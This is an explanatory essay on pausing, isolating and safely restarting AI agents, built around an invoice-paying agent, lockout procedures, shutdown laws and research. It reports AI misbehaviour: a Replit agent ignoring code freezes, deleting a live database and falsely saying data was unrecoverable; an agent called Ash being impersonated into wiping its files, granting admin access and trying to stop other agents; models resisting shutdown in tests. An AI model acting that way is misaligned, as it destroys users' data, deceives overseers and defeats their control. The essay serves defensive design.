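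Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles. The company changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that the fault could otherwise lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argued that a minimal risk condition is at best relative, and that Cruise should have been sure where everyone was, including anyone under the car, before the car moved after the crash. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman recommended that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision. He also suggested that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move away quickly.

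The European regulation has a relevant rule for autonomous mobile machinery, though it does not govern cars in San Francisco. A remote supervisor may move such a machine to a safe position only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras.

Cruise's software chose the wrong way to stop because it had misjudged the collision. A faulty agent could make the same kind of mistake if an operator lets it decide how to finish or tidy up its work. That decision should come from the operator or from a rule fixed in advance outside the agent.

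### Half-finished work

Suppose the invoice agent marked an invoice as paid when it queued the payment at 01:39. At 01:41 the fence blocks the payment, as the operator intended, but the accounts still show the invoice as paid. The supplier receives nothing, and the finance team has no reason to notice.

If the agent instead sends the payment first and the operator kills it before it updates the accounts, the paid invoice still looks unpaid. After a restart, the agent may pay it again.

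A third status can solve this. Before sending anything, the agent marks the invoice "payment started" and records the payment's key. If someone finds that status after a stop, they know to check with the bank before paying or closing the invoice. The record stays accurate however long the pause lasts, although the supplier may still need to hear about the delay.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rewinding an agent's conversation, by removing steps from the model's prompt, does not undo a file change or a request the agent has already sent. The paper cites research in which restoring a saved copy of the system recovered local files when rewinding the conversation had failed. In other research, holding outside actions in a buffer until software had checked them reduced irreversible mistakes. If an operator interrupts an agent while a payment is still in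 such a buffer, no one has to reverse the payment because it has not been sent.

Engineers who rewind an agent may also have to clear data from the server that runs the model, because these servers save time by keeping the results of processing earlier text. In 25 of 63 audited cases, results left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, even though the request no longer included the text from that work.

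*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests for agents, strictly limits what an agent may do until someone clears an interruption. The agent may check the state of its work, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report its status and ask for permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the interruption but carries on fails the test. An agent that paid the supplier to correct the accounts would also fail. This rule gives a faulty agent no excuse to continue, but a person then has to fix the invoice.

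### Effects that have already happened

If the agent paid a supplier twice at 01:35, pausing it at 01:40 does not bring the money back. Asking for a refund or reversing the payment would be a new effect, which a paused agent is not allowed to cause.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* separates these decisions. It describes six ways to intervene: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify an action, defer an action, or roll back a past effect. Keeping rollback separate from pausing is sensible because a correction can also be wrong. If the supplier had sent two invoices for the same amount, for example, reclaiming one payment would create a debt.

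A staff member should therefore check what happened, get approval for the correction and make it with their own credentials. They may have to do this before the repair is finished, since a bank may have only a short time to stop a transfer. Restoring the agent's access so it can correct its own mistake would end the pause early.

According to TechTarget, a technology publication, operators may be able to roll back a transaction interrupted by a kill switch and lose only that transaction's data. Rollback works best for databases and files that the company controls. It can't undo an email already sent to a supplier, which has to be corrected with another email.

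### Services that others depend on

If people or other programs will need an agent's service during the pause, a trusted replacement should take over that service before the agent stops.

The handover needs a careful order, because if two agents have authority at once, they may both pay the same invoice. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system for replacing work in progress when a user changes an agent's instructions. The system first revokes the old version's permission to publish output, then limits how much longer that version can run, and certifies which completed work the new version can inherit. When the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system released no obsolete output.

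That system manages the model's output rather than payments, but a company could use a similar order to replace the invoice agent:

1. Start the replacement without any authority to pay, and check that it works.
2. Raise the epoch at the payment service, so that the old agent can no longer pay anyone.
3. Give the replacement the service's record of accepted payments, including any whose outcome is still unknown.
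4. Give the replacement credentials for the new epoch, and let it take over any regular signal that other programs expect from the old agent.
5. Freeze the old agent, then deal with its schedules and delegated work.

Nobody can make payments between the second and fourth steps, but for payments a short gap is better than an overlap. For an agent that watches for fires, an overlap is better, because two alarms for the same fire do less harm than no alarm.

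The replacement also must not have the fault that caused the pause. A backup copy running the same model and instructions may have the same fault, so a simpler program or a person may be a better choice, even if the service becomes slower.

### Four ways to stop an agent

| Method | Time to stop | Possible harm meanwhile | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill at once | Often under a second for local processes | Little from those processes, but the stop may interrupt a step halfway | Half-finished work and outside carriers; anything held only in memory is lost |
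| Finish the current step | Until the step ends or reaches a time limit | Whatever the rest of the step does | More consistent records, the agent's memory and outside carriers |
| Reduce permissions | Until each service enforces the change | Anything the agent may still do, and anything services allow before the change takes effect | A running agent with less access, and possibly half-finished work |
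| Hand over | Minutes or longer, unless a replacement is ready | The old agent's actions until it loses authority, and the replacement's mistakes | A working service, and an old agent that still needs isolating |

For a planned repair, finishing the current step is usually best, because the engineer gets an intact agent and has fewer records to reconcile. If others depend on the agent, a handover should come first. Neither finishing the step nor handing over isolates the agent, so the operator still has to withdraw its credentials and check for carriers.

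In an emergency, killing the agent is the simplest choice when nobody trusts it or its framework. Reducing its permissions can be as quick if the affected services have fences, and it leaves the agent's memory intact for investigators. However, an invoice agent that can no longer pay suppliers but can still email them is not paused. Partial limits suit a fault in one tool when the rest of the agent works.

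### Whether a kill switch can cause an incident

One argument against kill switches is that a sudden stop can do more damage than the original fault. TechTarget describes a hard stop as a disruptive event that cuts network connections, ends running software, and revokes the keys of the agent and sometimes of associated agents. It also recommends that agents switch to a locked or limited mode if they lose contact with the system that controls them. This protects the company when a network fault blocks the kill command, but the same fault could halt healthy agents mid-task.

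One objection to a graceful stop is that it gives a faulty agent more time. TechTarget warns that a delay of even a few seconds can be very damaging. The agent may also be inclined to keep working. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a halt reaches an agent partway through checking a server. The experiment always leaves the agent with work to finish, because pressure to complete a task can compete with an instruction to stop.

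The reply is more convincing when the agent itself may be at fault, because finishing a step gracefully depends on the agent behaving properly. For routine repairs, the risk of disruption is the better basis for choosing a method. An operator can often limit both dangers by raising the epoch at once, giving local work a few seconds to finish, which the agent cannot extend, and then freezing or killing the agent from outside.

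Some steps still need the withdrawn authority to finish, such as the invoice marked as paid. The company should decide beforehand which unfinished state it prefers for each kind of step. For most invoices, a late payment is easier to correct than a double one, so the default should be to refuse the payment and flag the invoice for a person to check.

The operator also needs a quick way to apply these choices. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one person interviewed for the investigation said that staff abandoned it on the night of the accident because it was "too manually intensive". A single command that applies the chosen defaults would be easier to use at 01:40 than a long checklist.

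## Who can impose and lift a pause

A single pause command helps only if the right people can use it and nobody else can undo it. Under OSHA's standard, each worker normally removes their own lock, because they are the one who would get hurt if somebody restarted the machine too soon.

Restarting an agent too early rarely puts the engineer repairing it in physical danger. It is more likely to harm suppliers or customers, who cannot attach a lock themselves. The engineer should still control part of the pause, mainly because nobody else knows which settings are half-edited. An investigator should also control part of it, because only the investigator knows whether the evidence has been copied.

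### Absent owners and shift changes

Sometimes a worker goes home with the key. OSHA lets the employer remove that worker's lock, but only under a written procedure that staff have been trained to follow. The employer must:

1. verify that the worker is not at the facility;
2. make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is gone;
3. make sure the worker knows this before starting work there again.

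The employer must also show that the procedure is as safe as having the lock's owner remove it. The third step protects someone who comes back the next morning and reaches into a machine they believe is still locked.

At a shift change, the protection has to continue without a gap, and the employer needs a procedure for transferring locks between the outgoing and incoming workers. The standard doesn't specify a method. A simple one is for the incoming worker to attach a lock before the outgoing worker removes theirs. If the outgoing worker removes theirs first, anyone can turn the machine on before the incoming worker attaches the new one.

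When a contractor does the work, the contractor and the host company must tell each other about their lockout procedures. The host company must also make sure its own staff follow the contractor's restrictions.

### A system of holds for agents

The software equivalent of a personal lock could be a hold, a record that a named person needs the agent to stay paused. The agent would get new credentials only when no holds remained. Each hold would list the holder's name, the reason, what must happen before the hold is removed, and a deputy to contact if the holder is away.

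Suppose three people need the invoice agent paused for different reasons, and one of them finishes a shift during the pause:

| Time | What happens | Holds in place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 01:40 | The night operator pauses the agent after a suspected double payment | Night operator |
| 01:55 | An engineer begins a repair | Night operator, engineer |
| 02:30 | An investigator begins copying records | Night operator, engineer, investigator |
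| 04:00 | The engineer finishes | Night operator, investigator |
| 05:50 | The day operator arrives, tests the pause and adds a hold | Night operator, investigator, day operator |
| 06:00 | The night operator goes home | Investigator, day operator |
| 09:30 | The investigator finishes | Day operator |

With a single on/off setting, the engineer could have restarted the agent at 04:00 while the investigator was still copying records. The night shift on Piper Alpha made a similar mistake when they restarted the pump knowing only one of the two reasons it was off.

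Like the payment service's fence, the identity server has to check for holds and issue credentials in a single operation, so that nobody can add a hold in between. Removing the last hold should permit a restart without starting the agent.

A hold should never expire, but a timer can remind the person responsible for it. For example, if an investigator doesn't answer by 10:00, the system can contact a deputy while the agent stays paused. Credentials should instead expire unless somebody renews them, so that in both cases the agent has no access if nobody acts.

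Records of holds must be stored where the agent cannot edit them. Two of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could rewrite their own transcripts, and they could have deleted a hold stored in the same folder just as easily. A hold can also be lost by accident when an employee leaves, because some systems delete the employee's account and everything that belongs to it. Holds therefore need to stay in place after their holder's account is deleted.

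An administrator with full control of the database could still remove a hold. Requiring a second administrator's approval would make this harder, and a log on a separate system would make any removal visible.

A hold at one company does not apply to another company's computers. To cover the sub-agent, the invoice agent's owner and the outside provider would need an agreement, like the one between a factory and its contractors, on who can ask for a stop, who can lift it and how each side informs the other.

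### When nobody can reach a holder

Suppose the investigator forgets to remove the hold before boarding a ten-hour flight at 08:00. The agent stays off all day, suppliers wait for their money, and some may charge late fees. Staff can pay the urgent invoices by hand, and the deputy can remove the hold after checking the investigator's work. If the deputy is also away, the company needs an override.

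OSHA's three steps are a good model, but the first is harder with software because an engineer who is away from the site, unlike a factory worker, can still be working on the system remotely. Whoever removes the hold therefore has to look for open sessions and unfinished changes, and close the absent person's maintenance access. It should stay closed until that person confirms that they know the hold is gone.

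The manager who most wants the agent running again should not decide when to lift a pause. Who should decide also depends on the reason for the pause. Another engineer can usually tell whether a repair is complete, but restarting the agent during an investigation may overwrite irreplaceable evidence.

This procedure is probably excessive for an agent that only sorts photographs, and a team leader could reasonably lift any hold on it. For an agent that moves money, a day's delay will often do less harm than a mistaken restart. An override that is too easy to use will soon become the usual way to end a pause, so the company should review every use.

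### Stopping should be easier than restarting

Many people should be able to pause an agent, but only a few should be able to lift the pause. Anyone near an escalator may press its stop button, but people don't always do so. *The Law of Stop* describes a case at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Permission alone is therefore not enough, and staff who see an agent doing something strange need to know that the company expects them to pause it.

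Unnecessary stops can also do harm. A sudden halt can injure people on an escalator, and pausing an agent can leave its work half-finished. But a mistaken pause is usually easier to fix than a mistaken restart, so a company could let any employee who works with the invoice agent pause it and let only the holders lift the pause.

Even a stop command that many people can use needs a check on who is giving it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to take over an agent called Ash by posing as its owner, Chris, on the chat service Discord. One of them changed their display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash had already refused their requests. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused again.

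The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as Chris, mainly because of the name and tone. Following the researcher's instructions, Ash wiped the files containing its memory, tool settings and conversation records, and gave the researcher administrative access.

*The Law of Stop* cites this as a case in which an agent shut itself down for a stranger, but the original account is less clear. Its summary says that Ash complied with the shutdown, while a screenshot caption says only that Ash began preparing one. The stranger was also a researcher running a test. The loss of the files and of administrative control is better documented, and it was more serious because the owner could have reversed a shutdown.

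Giving Ash the owner's user ID would have helped on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues point out that other services may have no such stable identifier. *The Law of Stop* argues that a separate system, rather than the agent, should check who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority, then enforce it. For the invoice agent, staff would log in to the system that stores the holds, and a chat message claiming to come from the finance director would have no effect on them.

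In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added "holidays" that prescribed how Ash should behave. One holiday led Ash to try to shut down other agents. If an agent can stop other agents, an attacker who manipulates it can stop them too, so agents should need a person's approval to place holds on one another.

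### Instructions as tags and access as a lock

One way to apply lockout to agents is to treat an instruction to pause as a tag and the removal of access as a lock. Like a tag, an instruction doesn't physically prevent anything.

In July 2025, the software community SaaStr was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* recounts that its team declared code freezes, periods in which the agent was not supposed to change anything, and gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. It also deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. It falsely told the team that the data could not be recovered, but they later recovered it.

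Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database, and Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. Eleven warnings had already failed to stop the agent, and another would probably not have worked either.

Replit responded by changing the agent's database access. *Development and production*, in Replit's user documentation, explains that the agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database, so changes made there do not directly alter live data. The company also added a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it enforced a freeze.

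An instruction to pause is weaker than a tag in one respect, because it relies on the agent itself, which may be what has gone wrong. A tag warns other people, and whether they obey it doesn't depend on the machine.

An agent's promise to stop is no more reliable. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher whose privacy Ash had violated pressed it to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it could not block messages or halt its own processing, and it replied whenever somebody new addressed it. When its owner said the server belonged to Ash, it immediately agreed to stay.

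Revoking an agent's credentials is like opening a disconnect switch rather than applying a lock. It isolates the agent, but another administrator can restore the credentials a minute later, just as the labourer in Tennessee turned the mixer's breaker back on. Locking the agent out also requires something that prevents other administrators from restoring the credentials, such as a hold that the identity server enforces.

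Telling an agent to pause is still useful, because an agent that knows about the pause may finish its current step cleanly and may be less likely to treat refused requests as a fault to work around. A company can also test how its agent responds to the instruction. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work, including on real software development. Good results would give the company more reason to rely on the instruction, but it would still need a control that keeps the agent paused even if the agent ignores the instruction.

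### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document describing how it wants them to behave. Under this document, Claude may object when somebody with the proper authority wants to stop an action or pause the model entirely, but it should not try to prevent this through illegitimate means such as lying, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere.

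This rule covers people with proper authority, so the model may still have to work out who is giving the order, which Ash failed to do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In editions from late 2025, OpenAI told models not to pursue self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

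Both companies therefore ask their models to accept being stopped. *The Law of Stop* examined the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what they will do about severe risks. It found that the frameworks provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running.

Lockout protects workers from accidents, leftover energy and other people's mistakes, but it was designed for machines that have no goals and won't try to remove the lock. Some leading AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, although many of the results reviewed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggest that models don't tend to do this. A company pausing an agent therefore also has to keep the holds, the holders' logins and the controls that enforce the holds out of the agent's reach.

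The agent might also try to persuade someone who can lift the pause. If the paused invoice agent can still message the engineer, it can report that the fault is fixed and ask to resume. The engineer should check that claim and base the decision on tests and records the agent could not have altered.

### Legal duties to stop an AI system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations using these systems, to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

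Neither duty applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside it.

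*The Law of Stop* surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything. The rules differ in who can act:

| Jurisdiction | Who can stop or suspend an AI system or service |
|---|---|
| European Union | The person overseeing a high-risk system, or the deployer, once the duties apply |
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
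| Vietnam | Developers and providers must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension |
| China | Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service, for instance if it refuses to correct a violation |
| United States | No AI-specific law gives anyone the power to halt a running system |

American states have mostly required developers to report incidents. California and New York require reports of critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model. California also requires AI providers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps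 running for everyone else.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after certain incidents. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

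Without such a law, the US government has used other powers. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

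When an agent needs to be stopped, the technical means are often missing rather than the legal authority. *The Law of Stop* also used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, incidents involving false information or economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority to act, while those involving agents or physical systems mostly lacked the technical means. For agents, a duty to maintain a working stop mechanism would therefore help more than a new power to order a stop.

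None of the instruments in the survey specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, came close to doing so for companion chatbots. If a user twice showed credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop generating conversation until a human moderator reviewed what the user had said and decided what to do.

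*The Law of Stop* proposes emergency orders that would state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still needed. The time limit restrains a government's power over somebody else's business, so it does not conflict with a company's use of holds that never expire. When an order lapsed, the government's hold would end, but the company's own holds would keep the agent paused until the people who placed them had finished.

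## Restarting a paused agent

Once people have removed the last hold, the identity server can issue new credentials to the invoice agent. Someone still has to check that the agent is fit to use them, much as workers check a machine before restoring its power.

### Returning a machine to service

Under OSHA's standard, authorised employees release a machine from lockout as follows:

1. Inspect the work area, clear away tools and anything else that doesn't belong there, and make sure the machine's parts are intact.
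2. Check that everyone is out of the way.
3. Remove the locks.
4. Tell affected employees that the locks are off before anyone starts the machine.

A sample procedure attached to the standard adds a check that the controls are in neutral before workers remove the locks. If a worker tested the isolation with a switch and left the switch on, the machine could start as soon as the power returned. A live schedule or webhook can start an agent in the same way, so the operator should leave both off until the agent has passed its tests.

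Workers sometimes need power partway through a repair, for instance to see whether a part moves correctly. Under OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool*, they clear the tools, move people away, remove the locks, restore power and run the test, in that order. They then have to repeat the whole isolation procedure, including its final test, before anyone reaches back into the machine.

An engineer can often avoid this by testing a copy of the agent against a simulated payment service. If the test requires the real service, the other holders first have to agree to lift their holds. The agent then gets a short-lived credential that allows only the one-cent test payment. Afterwards the engineer withdraws the credential, raises the epoch to block any leftover requests, has the holds put back and tests the pause again.

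### Plans based on old facts

If the invoice agent restarts at 10:00, its plan is more than eight hours old. Finance staff may have paid an urgent invoice by hand in the meantime, or a supplier may have cancelled one. The payment service's fence would not stop the agent from paying either invoice, because the agent now has valid credentials.

The agent may not realise that its facts are old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents do not, by default, account for the time that passes between messages. Even with timestamps, the agents' choices about when to recheck something did not match human preferences. Newer models may do better, but it is safer for the restart procedure to make the agent recheck its facts.

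Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save an agent's state and restore it later, and found no general mechanism for rechecking outside facts after a restore. They then ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored a randomly chosen saved state. In 198 of the 1,735 runs, something outside the saved state had changed in a way that mattered to the task. One system, E2B, saves a whole sandbox, including running programs, and kept the agent's files and memory consistent. It still accounted for 55 of those 198 runs because no snapshot includes the outside world.

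These tests rolled agents back to an earlier point instead of pausing them for hours, and few tasks involved outside services, so the rate for paused business agents could be quite different. Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 phrases in the agents' state whose meaning depended on the circumstances, most often "now". A saved note to pay everything due today changes meaning if the pause lasts until tomorrow. Writing the date in the note avoids this.

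An out-of-date plan caused a major outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, the company's database service. One program regularly produced new plans for these addresses, and three copies of a second program applied them. The outage developed like this:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
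2. Another copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
4. The faster copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service's main regional entry point.

The automation could not repair this, so engineers repaired it by hand. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and said it would fix the flaw and add protections before switching it back on. The delayed copy was slow rather than paused, but a restarted agent can make the same mistake if it checked an invoice before the pause and pays it afterwards. The agent needs to check the invoice again immediately before paying.

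### Missed jobs and backlogs

The operator suspended the 02:00 payment job at 01:41. If the job runs on Kubernetes, what happens when somebody switches the schedule back on at 10:00 depends largely on whether the schedule has a starting deadline. The official documentation page *CronJob* explains that runs due during a suspension count as missed. By default, a schedule has no starting deadline, and Kubernetes starts missed work as soon as the suspension ends. The payment job would then start at about 10:00, perhaps before anyone had tested the agent, and might pay an invoice that staff had already paid by hand.

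With a starting deadline of one hour, Kubernetes would skip the 02:00 run and run the job the next night. The operator should set this deadline before ending the suspension. A deadline of less than ten seconds may prevent the job from ever starting, because Kubernetes checks its schedules only every ten seconds.

The documentation does not make clear whether every missed run starts or only one. *Investigate startingDeadlineSeconds setting for kubernetes CronJobs*, a Wikimedia Phabricator work log from the organisation behind Wikipedia, records a 2025 test by engineers in which only one job started. After a five-night pause, the payment job would therefore run once, but that run could still send five nights' payments if it pays everything that is due.

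Jobs that run often may not catch up after a long pause. If a schedule without a deadline has missed more than 100 runs, Kubernetes logs an error instead of starting the job. A job due every minute would catch up after a one-hour pause but not after a two-hour one.

Held messages, stored webhooks and retries from other companies can also arrive together when an agent restarts. AWS had this problem after it restored DynamoDB's addresses at 02:25. Another AWS system tried to renew its leases on a very large number of physical servers. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. At 04:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared their queues. The system had all its leases back by 05:28, three hours after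 AWS restored the addresses.

An invoice queue is unlikely to collapse like that. Releasing it slowly is still worthwhile because someone can step in after the first wrong payment instead of the fiftieth.

### Faults saved in memory

Suppose the invoice agent paid a supplier twice because it had saved a rule to resend a payment whenever the bank was slow to reply. If an engineer moved the agent to a better model and restarted it, the saved rule might still cause another double payment.

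In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that change their own memory, tools or skills (procedures saved for reuse) as they work. They argue that a rollback should cover the original memory and anything that came from it, including summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outputs in other systems. For example, the invoice agent might have copied its retry rule into a skill or into a shared file that the sub-agent reads. Deleting the original note would leave any such copy in use. The survey includes an attack in which a harmful skill survived the deletion of the record it came from.

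Engineers should quarantine suspect material and trace its copies before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy evidence of where the copies went. Chen and colleagues add that anyone who claims recovery should state which copies engineers repaired and tested, and which places they could not inspect. They found little research on repairing these copies or on testing agents after learning resumes, so a company cannot assume that a standard clean-up will work.

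A reviewer should check the agent's memory for outdated facts, even if they had nothing to do with the fault. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research on memory stores that only add entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents with these stores did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate, so a reviewer should, for example, withdraw a supplier's old bank details instead of just adding the new ones.

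### The same session or a clean one

Resuming the same session preserves unfinished work and the agent's record of what it has already tried, but also the old plan and possibly the fault that prompted the pause. If the operator unfreezes the agent's processes, they continue exactly where they stopped, before anyone can tell the agent how long it was paused. It is safer to load the saved conversation into a new process, with the current time and a list of what has changed.

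Frameworks also differ in what "resume" does. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) found that three major frameworks document three incompatible ways of resuming, and that two of the frameworks break their own stated or implied rules. The behaviour can get worse between minor releases, so a company should test it again after every update.

A clean session avoids the old conversation but loses what was in it, such as a manager's instruction not to pay a disputed invoice. A summary of the conversation may not preserve that instruction. In one set of tests cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, software that condensed long sessions kept an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints, while extracting the constraints separately preserved most of them. The agent can also lose track of things it created in the old session, such as a login it requested but never recorded. A session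 that loads the same memory files and skills is not really clean.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a compromise for scientific agents in which a resumed run keeps its place in the work, but the software rebuilds its prompt, tools and rules from the current versions. This would keep an agent from following instructions that the company replaced during the pause, although the saved work could still contain errors.

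Whether to resume the old session or start clean depends mainly on where the fault was. If a network card failed during a week-long analysis, resuming the session makes sense. The invoice agent should start clean, because its own reasoning may have caused the double payment and the bank's records can replace most of what it loses.

### A restart in order

Lu would require a checked configuration and a review of any saved state before testers restart an agent. For the invoice agent, a full restart could have five steps:

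| Step | Evidence needed | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review saved state | The cause of the fault, the approved settings, and a list of the memory, skills and shared files checked, including any that nobody could inspect | The engineer who made the repair and a second engineer |
| 2. Discard or reapprove queued work | The bank's record for each payment, and confirmation that the invoice is still due | Finance staff |
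| 3. Issue fresh credentials under epoch 8 | No remaining holds, a refused test of the old credentials, and schedules and webhooks still off | The day operator |
| 4. Test with narrow permissions | Repeated runs of the case that caused the fault, with results checked at the payment service | The second engineer |
| 5. Restore the rest | Normal results at each stage before the next begins | The day operator, with the finance staff's agreement |

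For the first step, the company can use a check from *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors. Before the model may act, the benchmark's software compares the restored state with recorded tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints. A match shows that the restored state is what the system saved, but not that the saved state was right, so an engineer still has to read it.

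In the second step, finance staff should rely on the bank's records, not the agent's. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action and the step that saved its record. Resuming went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. The resumed agent either repeated an action it had already taken or skipped one it had not. If the bank never received the payment queued at 01:39 and the invoice is still due, staff can approve a new request, which should have the same payment key as the old one.

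Credentials come third so that nothing in the queue can use them before somebody has reviewed it.

One successful test in the fourth step would prove little, because an agent may act differently each time. When Wu and colleagues replayed work three times from the same saved state, they found differences that could alter the task's outcome in 1,174 of the 1,735 runs. If a fault appears in one run in 20, the chance of missing it in 20 independent tests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. It takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent. Most of these tests can use a simulated bank, and the last few can make tiny payments through the real one. The tests should include a slow reply from the bank, since a faulty retry rule would have no effect without one.

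The operator then restores permissions in stages, perhaps starting with small payments that a person approves one by one. Before the agent makes any payment without approval, the operator tells the finance staff to stop paying invoices by hand. Otherwise, the staff and the agent might both pay the same supplier. The operator restores the 02:00 schedule last, with a starting deadline. If anything goes wrong, the operator raises the epoch to 9 and pauses the agent again.
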